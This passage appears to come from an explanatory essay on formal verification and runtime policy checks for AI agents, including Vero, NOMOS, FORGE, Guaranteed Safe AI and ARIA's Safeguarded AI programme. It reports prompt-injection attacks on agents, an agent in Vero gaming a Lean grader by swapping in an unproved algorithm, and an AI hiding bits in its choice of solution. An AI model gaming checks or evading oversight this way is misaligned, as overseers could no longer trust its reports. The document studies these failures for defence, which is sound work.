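A rule about single calls is easy to get round. A limit of £500 per payment allows ten payments of £500, so the program has to add up the payments already made. Other rules concern the order of calls. *Soteria* (2026) gives the example that an agent must look up a reservation before it cancels the same one. If $a_i$ is the agent's $i$-th call, the rule is

$$\forall i, x.\ \ a_i = \mathrm{cancel}(x) \ \Rightarrow\ \exists j < i.\ \ a_j = \mathrm{lookup}(x).$$

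The right rule may also depend on the user's request. An agent should be allowed to send money if the user asked it to refund whoever paid them last week, but not if the user asked for a summary of their inbox. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a new policy for each request. For the refund, the agent must first list the transactions, and may then pay only a sender and an amount that appear among last week's. The model that writes the policy is given only the request and the tools' documentation, so an attacker can't influence it by planting instructions in an email.

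Tiffany and colleagues then assumed the worst case, in which an attacker fully controls the agent, and checked whether each policy would permit the attack. The policies ruled out 93 to 95 per cent of attacks on AgentDojo, a standard test of agent security, and 62 to 85 per cent on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks. The agents completed nearly as many tasks with a policy as without one. But a vague request leads to a loose policy, and an attacker can still make an agent stop working, because inaction doesn't violate the policy.

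### Turning a written policy into rules

Companies often already have a written policy. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to turn the policy's sentences into rules, and an ordinary program to check and enforce them. The program takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so if an injected instruction makes the agent state that the user has approved a transfer, the statement has no effect.

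They tested this on simulated customer service, counting the share of state-changing calls, such as cancellations, that broke the policy:

| | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% (234 of 353) | 2.6% (3 of 116) |
| Retail | 30.8% (188 of 611) | 6.9% (40 of 582) |

The count covers only the parts of the policy encoded for the comparison. On the airline tasks, the agent also made only a third as many state-changing calls when the rules were enforced, but it completed no fewer tasks.

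Yu and colleagues' program repaired or rejected 29 of the 79 airline rules and 7 of the 53 retail rules that the language model proposed, because they had structural defects. One retail rule blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools that log users in. The program can detect this defect by comparing names, because the tool that would satisfy the condition is also on the list of blocked tools.

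A well-formed rule can also misstate the policy it came from. One telecom policy required staff to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The rule derived from it banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they are legitimate. Replaying old conversations exposed the mistake, because the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations that had gone well.

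Strict rules can make an agent much less useful. On a set of workplace messaging tasks, repairing one rule cut successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none, but the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 57 to 14 per cent. In a banking test, the rules blocked payment of a genuine bill because its account number appeared only in the bill file, where an attacker could have planted a false one.

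Most of these rules concern what the agent has already done. The tank's shield also guarantees that a safe action will always remain, but Yu and colleagues' checks do not. Two of their rules can each block the tool needed to satisfy the other, which leaves the agent stuck. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes CaMeLoT, a system that checks the agent's whole plan before the first step.

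### What a program can decide about an action

A program can enforce "no payment above £500" because the amount is a number in the call. It can't enforce "no misleading email" in the same way, because whether an email misleads depends on the facts, what the reader already believes and what the sender left out. The text doesn't contain this information, so it is hard to define "misleading" in terms of the text.

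| Requirement | Can a program decide it? |
|---|---|
| No payment above £500 | Yes, from the call |
| No more than £500 in total | Yes, from the record of earlier calls |
| Refund only someone who paid last week | Yes, from the transaction list |
| No private calendar details in emails | Only through a stricter substitute |
| The email summarises the document faithfully | No |
| The email does not mislead | No |

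*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that the value of checks like those in the middle rows depends as much on what the system records about the agent's actions as on the language of the rules. For example, a rule about payment recipients cannot work if the record omits the recipient.

For the calendar requirement, *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) suggests blocking all emails once the agent has read the calendar. A program can easily check this rule, and it keeps calendar details out of emails. However, it also blocks every harmless email the agent might send afterwards.

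Tiffany and colleagues instead pass such questions to another language model, which answers yes or no about the particular email and document. They describe this as a best effort and accept that, in general, no policy can permit only appropriate behaviour. The judging model is learned and has no specification, so an email that passes has no formal guarantee. Yu and colleagues' system leaves out rules about what an agent may say.

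Even a condition that a program can check may depend on human judgement. Wang and colleagues' rule about family members requires somebody to list them. In their example, a user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob, meaning their son, but might also have a friend or colleague called Bob. The program can check whether an account is on the list, but not whether it belongs to the Bob the user meant.

### How a checker accepts code from an untrusted author

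An agent's output can also be a program, and then the specification may cover the whole task. A complete specification of a sorting routine, for example, requires only that the output be in order and contain exactly the same items as the input. The check happens once, before the code runs, and covers every input.

The customer writes the specification, and the author supplies code with a proof that the code meets it. A proof checker confirms that each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic. Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical, so the customer doesn't need to trust the author or know how the author found the proof.

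Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, give an example from a small banking program. For every account name $n$ and ledger $L$,

$$\neg\,\mathrm{exists}(n, L) \ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{balance}\big(n, \mathrm{create}(n, L)\big) = 0.$$

A new account must have a balance of zero. The author decides how to write the three functions, and the checker accepts any version with a valid proof.

An untrusted author can still try to change what the checker is checking. Ye and colleagues' grader, which tests code and proofs written by AI agents in Lean, therefore takes several precautions:

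- **The specification stays fixed.** The grader copies only the agent's permitted sections into a fresh version of the project, so the agent can't weaken a requirement.
- **Only Lean's three standard axioms count.** An agent could otherwise assume what it had to prove. This rule rejected 368 results, mostly because the proof relied on Lean's compiler to evaluate a claim instead of on the proof checker.
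- **The grader looks for misleading definitions.** An agent could, for example, redefine "less than or equal to" so that it always holds, which would make every list sorted.

In a program for finding shortest paths, the agent used a trick that was harder to detect. It defined its function as whatever answer the specification counts as correct, which made the proof trivial. It then used a Lean instruction to run an unproved algorithm in its place. The algorithm matched the reference program on all 20,440 test graphs, so testing would not have exposed the trick. The grader now rejects any submission that uses that instruction in its program code.

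### Vero: building whole verified projects

Vero is a benchmark of 43 software projects with 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. Ye and colleagues adapted 30 of the projects from Python code and 13 from projects already written in formal languages. The projects range from calendar arithmetic to cryptography and smart contracts. In one mode, the agent writes both the code and the proofs, and in the other it proves existing code correct. A project counts as solved only if the agent proves every specification, because a bug could go undetected if any specification is left unproved.

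Each agent had 90 minutes per project:

| Model | Solved, writing code and proofs | Solved, proofs only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, very high reasoning effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning effort | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

Stronger models have since appeared, so these figures are better evidence of which specifications are difficult than of what agents can do now. When writing both code and proofs, the best agent proved 87 per cent of all specifications, but the unproved ones left 16 projects incomplete. In a smart contract called Piggybank, every agent proved the same 17 of 23 specifications in both modes. Those 17 each concern a single call to the contract. The other six concern every state or history that a sequence of calls can produce, so proving them requires a property that every call preserves.

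An agent that writes both the code and the proof can choose a program that is easy to verify. In one project, the program must find the cheapest way to assign workers to jobs. The reference program uses an efficient method and is 409 lines long. Three of the four agents wrote a program that tries every possible assignment, and proved all 19 specifications. When they had to verify the efficient program, they proved only 12. For 20 workers and 20 jobs, the simple program would compare about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ assignments, which would make it too slow to use. It still meets all 19 specifications because none of them limits the running time.

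### Generated controllers for robots

Safety-critical software is often written in languages such as Java or C, which have no built-in proof checker. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built FORGE, a system that verifies Java code written by Claude Opus 4.8. They tested it on controllers for a ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. FORGE translates the Java into formal models and checks them with three verifiers. One checks conditions on each change of operating mode, and the other two look for different ways the controller could get stuck. FORGE turns each failure into instructions for the next draft of the code.

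All 15 runs produced a controller that passed every check, after two or three drafts. None of the 30 controllers written in a single attempt passed, and 11 did not compile. In another 15 runs, the model received compiler errors and other feedback but no verification results, and every final draft failed at least one verifier. This is good evidence that the controllers in the first 15 runs passed because of the verifiers' feedback.

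This result is weaker evidence that the controllers are safe, because FORGE generates the conditions on mode changes from the Java itself. A controller that consistently switches to the wrong mode could therefore satisfy them. Wei and colleagues also haven't proved that the translation from Java preserves the program's meaning, so the translator is part of the trusted base. An early version of FORGE sometimes asked the verifiers to prove only the statement "true", in which case the first draft would have passed without any verification. Wei and colleagues corrected the templates and added a check for such empty requirements.

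### A sorting function that sorts nothing

Suppose a customer asks for a sorting function and requires only that the output be in order, forgetting the clause about permutations. An agent could then submit the function that always returns an empty list, with a proof in Lean:

```
def sort (l : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sort_correct : ∀ l, Sorted (sort l) :=
  fun _ => Sorted.nil
```

`Sorted.nil` is the rule that an empty list is sorted, so the proof is valid and the checker accepts it.

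The customer would notice this the first time the program ran, and might add clauses until the output looked right. Each row of the table adds one requirement to those above it and gives an output for the input [2, 1, 2] that still passes:

| Added requirement | Output that passes |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | [ ] |
| It has as many elements as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| Every element of the output is in the input | [1, 1, 1] |
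| Every element of the input is in the output | [1, 1, 2] |
| Each number occurs equally often in both | [1, 2, 2] |

Only the last requirement guarantees the right answer. The fourth output is the most dangerous, because a program that fails only on lists with repeated numbers could pass many tests. An agent could produce such a program without malice, just by looking for the code that is easiest to verify, as Vero's agents did with the assignment problem.

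### How often specifications are wrong

Vero also provides a measure of errors in specifications that people have already reviewed. Ye and colleagues let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy, that it conflicted with another one or that the reference program violated it. They confirmed 38 defects in 9 of the 43 projects, about 1.4 per cent of all specifications, and repaired them before the evaluation:

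| Defect | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong translation of a definition or its meaning | 18 |
| Missing condition on the inputs or operations | 17 |
| Mismatch with the reference program | 2 |
| Direct conflict between specifications | 1 |

In the direct conflict, one specification required a function to accept "=", which some text encodings use as padding, and another required the function to reject it. In another project, four specifications compared counts that could become too large for a 64-bit number. The first repair was also wrong, and one of the agents caught the mistake.

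Two agents searched for defects and found 33 and 30, with 25 in common. If their searches had been independent, this overlap would suggest a total of about $33 \times 30 / 25 \approx 40$, so about two would remain unfound. But the agents probably miss the same difficult cases, which would make 40 an underestimate.

The search also can't find specifications that are too weak, because they give an agent nothing to refute. Ye and colleagues rely on human review to catch these. The 1.4 per cent therefore covers only one kind of error, and nobody knows how many reviewed specifications omit something important.

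A high rate of successful proofs doesn't show that the specifications capture what the programs should do. Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2026), in *Learning-Infused Formal Reasoning*, report that verification succeeded for 83 to 95 per cent of the specifications that language models wrote for C programs. But a sorting function that always returns an empty list would also pass verification if its specification required only that the output be sorted.

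### Checking a computation and checking the world

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) distinguishes computational from semantic verification. Computational verification establishes that an output meets a stated condition, given the system's inputs. Semantic verification would establish that the output is true of the world, for example that a diagnosis is correct. Koomullil attempts only computational verification, because semantic verification would require a formal description of the world.

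A program can check everything that matters about a sorting result, because only the list's contents and order need checking. For a payment, it can verify that the amount is below the limit and the account is on an approved list, but not that the money is going to the intended recipient rather than someone else with the same name.

Computational checks can also be incomplete. Koomullil had an agent work with files in a closed test environment and used Lean to check conditions before and after each action. The checks blocked 67 per cent of the unsafe actions that Koomullil injected, below the target of 95 per cent but above the 28 per cent blocked by a list of forbidden patterns. They blocked no legitimate actions. Someone could use the log of missed actions to find and add the missing conditions, but only after the agent had acted.

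Another of Koomullil's examples is a medical assistant that recommends a drug and reports 95 per cent support for its claims. The drug's label contradicts one of them, that the patient's kidney function is within the drug's permitted range. Koomullil's system adds up the weight of the contradicted claims and blocks the recommendation if the total exceeds a threshold. Lean can verify that the system applies this rule correctly. But the system uses a language model to check whether the label contradicts a claim, and if the model makes an error, the system can apply the rule correctly and still approve the wrong drug.

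## Guaranteed safe AI: specifying effects on the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes writing formal descriptions of the world, which Koomullil's checks do not use. Engineers would specify which effects on the world are acceptable instead of what a network computes, and a program would have to approve the AI's outputs before they took effect.

The water tank's shield already works this way, using a rough model, a rule and a program that finds the safe actions. Dalrymple and colleagues want to apply the same approach to medicine, power grids and eventually AI systems more intelligent than people, but nobody has a model of these as simple as the tank's.

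### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three parts. The world model describes what could happen after each action the AI might take. The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier calculates whether the AI meets the specification in the world model and produces evidence that others can check.

Let $\pi$ be the AI's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed so far. The world model $m$ takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification $\varphi$ gives each pair of policy and model a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody is harmed. The AI passes if the verifier can show that $\varphi(\pi, m)$ lies in an agreed range, for example above 0.999.

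The model returns a set of distributions because people often don't know the probabilities. Suppose an AI runs a cooling system whose pump fails on somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of days, and the engineers have no grounds for choosing a figure within that range. A probabilistic specification might be

$$\Pr_p[\text{failure within 30 days}] \le 0.05 \quad \text{for every distribution } p \text{ that the model allows.}$$

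If the days are independent, the chance of a failure is $1 - 0.999^{30}$, or 3.0 per cent, at the lower rate and $1 - 0.997^{30}$, or 8.6 per cent, at the higher one. The verifier must use the higher rate, so it rejects the system. Setting the limit at 5 per cent is a decision about acceptable risk, which Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally make by collective deliberation.

The model may also be wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy that is provably safe for $n$ steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, this lower bound is 90.5 per cent for 1,000 steps but 36.8 per cent for 10,000, which is one reason to approve a system for a limited time and then verify it again. The value of $\epsilon$ has to come from outside the proof, because the proof is only about the model.

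### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would give if someone built it successfully:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No measured guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | People judge by intuition | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people wrote | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
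| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few simple properties | Randomised tests from a template |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they fit the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks defining some concepts | Automated search for failures |
| 5 | None needed: the requirement holds in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, guided by the AI's internal states |
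| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want in any situation | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | – | – | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

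"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" recommends a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. But a strong verifier can't make up for a weak world model. A level 9 bound computed in a level 1 simulator is sound only for that simulator, which nobody understands. The proofs about emergency braking with generated camera images come close to this case.

A level 4 specification can use concepts that people can't define by hand, such as Cheng and colleagues' "the road bends right", but the proof then depends on a network defining the concept correctly.

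Many safety specifications would need a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch one in which an action causes harm if its outcome is worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose outcomes range from 0 to 1. An AI prescribes a drug, the patient ends up at 0.4, and another drug would have led to 0.8. If the default is 0.6, the prescription caused harm. But if most people with this disease fare badly and the default is therefore 0.3, it didn't. The definition is precise, but someone has to choose the default and assign a number to every outcome. They present it only as a starting point.

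### What a DNA machine would have to prove

A DNA synthesiser builds DNA from a sequence that a customer supplies. Medical researchers depend on these machines, but a customer could also order part of a dangerous virus for use in an attack. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes using proofs to block such an attack at every stage. An AI that designs molecules would release only designs that were "provably safe for humans", and a synthesiser would not run without a proof of safety.

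Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only proof is enough to ensure safety. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since a computer has finitely many states, they conclude that if one of its safety properties has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a capable enough AI may find that way. This is right in principle for a computer with a complete formal description, though the proof may be far too long to find. The argument doesn't extend to DNA and people, because nobody has complete axioms for human biology. A harmless DNA sequence could lack a proof of safety because the axioms leave something out.

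Dalrymple and colleagues describe two versions of the DNA problem. In one, an AI must verify that a sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound, which requires a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. In the other, a synthesiser provably can't make "certain pathogens". They list this second version among tasks that need no complex specification or world model.

The second version is an ordinary program specification. If $B$ is a list of banned sequences, it is

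$$\forall x.\ \ \mathrm{made}(x) \Rightarrow x \notin B.$$

This permits any sequence that isn't on the list, including a pathogen that nobody has thought to add. Omohundro has since explained that he and Tegmark meant a list $W$ of approved sequences, which a biosafety board might draw up. The condition is then $\mathrm{made}(x) \Rightarrow x \in W$. It blocks unknown pathogens, but also every harmless new sequence until the board approves it.

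*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, suggests a version between the broad and narrow ones. It would prove only that a virus can't enter human cells. A program would compare every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair could let the virus in. With 30 viral proteins and 3,000 surface proteins, for instance, there would be 90,000 pairs. The check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable if it never wrongly approves a virus.

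| Version | World model | Specification | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe for humans | Human biology | The design harms nobody | A proof for each design |
| Bounded risk | How molecular structure relates to disease | Risk of harmful use below a limit | A bound for each sequence |
| No cell entry | How viral proteins interact with the surface of human cells | No viral protein lets the virus in | Every pair of proteins |
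| Listed sequences | The machine and its control program | No banned sequence, or only approved ones | The program, once |

Each row is easier to specify than the one above it, but the proof covers less of the original worry. The cell-entry check doesn't cover DNA that does harm without a virus, for example after someone inserts it into a cell by gene editing. The list check doesn't involve biology, but biologists still have to decide what goes on the list, and the machine will follow the list even where they made a mistake.

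Even the list check needs a small world model, because the proof covers only the control program. The safety guarantee fails if someone can bypass that program and operate the machine's pumps directly. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want secure hardware that checks a formal condition before the device acts and erases its cryptographic keys if someone tampers with it.

### The objection that no such world model exists

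Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about systems of symbols, and the physical world isn't one. For example, engineers used a formal tool to show that the software of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021 was free of certain internal faults. They proved nothing about landing on Mars, or even about whether a transistor would fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would still leave four-fifths of it.

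Dickson's next objection is that the necessary models are far out of reach. To predict exactly what a new virus does to a person, a program would have to simulate the virus and the body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, which had 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. A simulation also needs data about its starting state. Scientists at Google spent years mapping one millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that people have to measure.

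Hatfield-Dodds, who also doubts that anyone can verify a large model's weights, argues that the proposal moves the difficulty without solving it, because its supporters now have to convince people that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why. He says that proving DNA is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

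The proof about the taxiing aircraft has this weakness because its model leaves out wind, and further proofs would not reveal the omission.

### The reply that a model can be vague and still be right

Ammann answers that a world model has to be sound, meaning that all its claims about the world are true, but doesn't have to be exact. A model that only places a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct even if nobody knows the exact temperature, and it is enough if the specification only requires the temperature to stay below 60. The water tank's model also gave only a limit, allowing any outflow up to 1 litre a second.

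Not every proof requires a simulation. Omohundro, commenting on Dickson's post, gives the example of a weight on a spring, which obeys $m\,\ddot{x} = -kx$. Here $m$ is the mass, $k$ the stiffness of the spring, and $x$ the distance from the rest position. The total energy $E = \frac{1}{2}m\dot{x}^2 + \frac{1}{2}kx^2$ never changes, and neither term can be negative, so $|x| \le \sqrt{2E/k}$ at all times. With $m = 1$, $k = 4$ and a starting speed of 6 at the rest position, $E$ is 18 and the weight never moves more than 3 units away. The proof fails if someone pushes the weight. It also works only because physicists know the equation and found a quantity that stays constant, and nobody has such an equation for a virus in a human body.

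Omohundro also gives the example of bridges, which engineers build with great confidence by following design rules. A program could realistically prove that an AI's bridge design follows those rules. But confidence that the bridge will stand comes mostly from experiments and long experience with the rules, since the proof shows only that the design follows them. There may be no comparable experience for a new kind of AI acting in a new situation.

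Supporters also say that critics attack a broader claim than the 2024 paper makes. In their view, Dickson fairly criticises Tegmark and Omohundro's strongest statements, but then treats the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues as if it made the same ones. This complaint is right about the list check, which doesn't require simulated bodies. It is only half right about the paper, because the paper's worked example is the bounded-risk version, which uses a model linking molecules to disease and can fairly be criticised.

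Ammann and Dickson also disagree about certainty. Ammann rejects the choice between a perfect guarantee and a mere estimate, since a verifier can prove that a risk is at most 1 per cent. Dickson had already objected that estimating the risk of a dangerous pathogen at even 1 per cent is worth much less than a guarantee that the machine will never make one. Small risks also add up over many uses. If each order carries an independent one-in-a-million risk of disaster, a million orders carry a 63 per cent chance of at least one. A useful bound would have to be so small that even a slight error in the world model could outweigh it.

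Dalrymple and colleagues make two more general replies. The first is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can dispute them. That is an advantage over a company's private judgement, though an explicit assumption can still be false. The second is that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, accurate enough world models must be possible. This may be true, but the AI's knowledge could be spread across billions of weights, and the proposal needs a model that people can audit.

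### Harm outside the model

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a range of possible human behaviour without assigning probabilities to it. The wider the range, the safer the assumption, but if the range includes every possible behaviour, almost no useful action can be proved safe.

Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots and recommends it for areas with well-established science, such as electrical grids and supply chains. But she also intends it for AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. A commenter on her post asks how anyone would write a sound model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Another critic, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted, complains that advocates limit the approach to closed, well-understood areas when discussing its feasibility, but call for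 rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when arguing for its importance.

Part of Ammann's answer is to restrict what the AI can communicate. Suppose the AI must solve a problem and prove that its solution is the only correct one. It can only give that solution or decline, so a hidden message could carry at most one bit. If 1,024 solutions would pass the check, its choice among them could carry $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits. Requiring a unique solution limits manipulation without any model of psychology, but most practical problems have many acceptable solutions.

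Even software can cause harm that is hard to specify. Another commenter on Dickson's post imagines a program that sends a series of normal requests to an old database server on the internet and triggers an unknown bug. Engineers can specify what their own program does, but to specify that it never breaks anything elsewhere, they would need a description of every system it might reach. They could require it to have no outside effects, but then it would be useless. Effects on biological systems are even harder to specify, because nobody has a complete description of how those systems work.

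### Chlipala's case for a simple top-level statement

Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist who builds software and hardware together with machine-checked proofs, worries instead about complex specifications, which in his experience are the greatest risk to assurance. The program has to deal with everything in the specification, and the proof has to refer to everything in both. Requirements can also interact, so each pair may need its own argument. Ten requirements form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950.

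Chlipala therefore wants to keep human values out of the top-level statement of what an AI must do. He compares people to a legacy system, old and complicated software that engineers have to work around, because evolution never favoured values that a program could easily understand. An AI whose specification required it to discover human values might also manipulate people to learn their preferences faster. He also questions, on philosophical grounds, why humans, rather than some other level of organisation in nature, should define the goal.

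Chlipala's technical remedy comes from ordinary verification. A proof about a C program normally depends on a formal definition of the C language, which is long and easy to get wrong. If engineers also verify the compiler and the processor, the final theorem can describe only what the finished machine does. The definition of C becomes an internal step, and a mistake in it will either make the larger proof fail or not matter. Chlipala suggests that an AI could similarly build detailed models of people and prove that the models serve some simpler goal, without anyone having to trust the models themselves.

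Finding the simpler goal is difficult. The outermost requirement for a computer can be a statement about the signals it sends and receives, and for a car it can be a minimum distance. People haven't agreed on an equivalent for an AI that acts throughout society. If the top-level statement doesn't mention people, whoever writes it needs a convincing reason why meeting it would be good for people, and the proof wouldn't cover that reason. Chlipala grants that nobody may be clever enough to find a suitable statement, but thinks it's worth trying.

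### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas to come up in these debates is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page described the early plan for a common language and platform in which people could maintain world models and specifications and check proofs. Other teams would train AI to use the platform, and a third group would apply it to physical systems. Under its original thesis, the programme also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a verifier that approves each output.

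By late November 2025, ARIA had cancelled the main machine-learning strand. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain the necessary skills without special funding. For the first demonstration, he proposed a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

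In the May 2026 revision of the *Safeguarded AI* thesis, Ammann, now the programme's director, reports that £18 million has moved from machine learning to tools. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. Its applications start with cybersecurity and later extend to physical systems such as energy networks and medical devices.

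The toolkit was still in development at that point. ARIA had committed all the money for it, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. The planned tools would let many AI agents work on large proofs at once and store each theorem only after a checker had accepted it. They would also help people review specifications by showing edge cases and hidden assumptions. Ammann expects this review to matter more as proofs become easier to produce, because people will still have to trust the specifications and assumptions. ARIA has also funded six teams to study social questions, such as whose preferences a specification should reflect.

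Good evidence suggests that the new focus is feasible. In an earlier programme, DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested formally verified components on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Ammann reports that the components, including an operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers. The main obstacle was the labour of writing the proofs, which AI can now greatly reduce.

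The demonstrations ARIA now prioritizes mostly concern software behavior, which engineers already know how to specify. They will provide less evidence about whether anyone can specify an AI's effects on people. The critic from the 2024 workshop welcomes better software security but doesn't regard it as a plan for AI safety. Others answer that the two are connected, because careful controls on an AI offer little protection once someone has stolen a copy of it.
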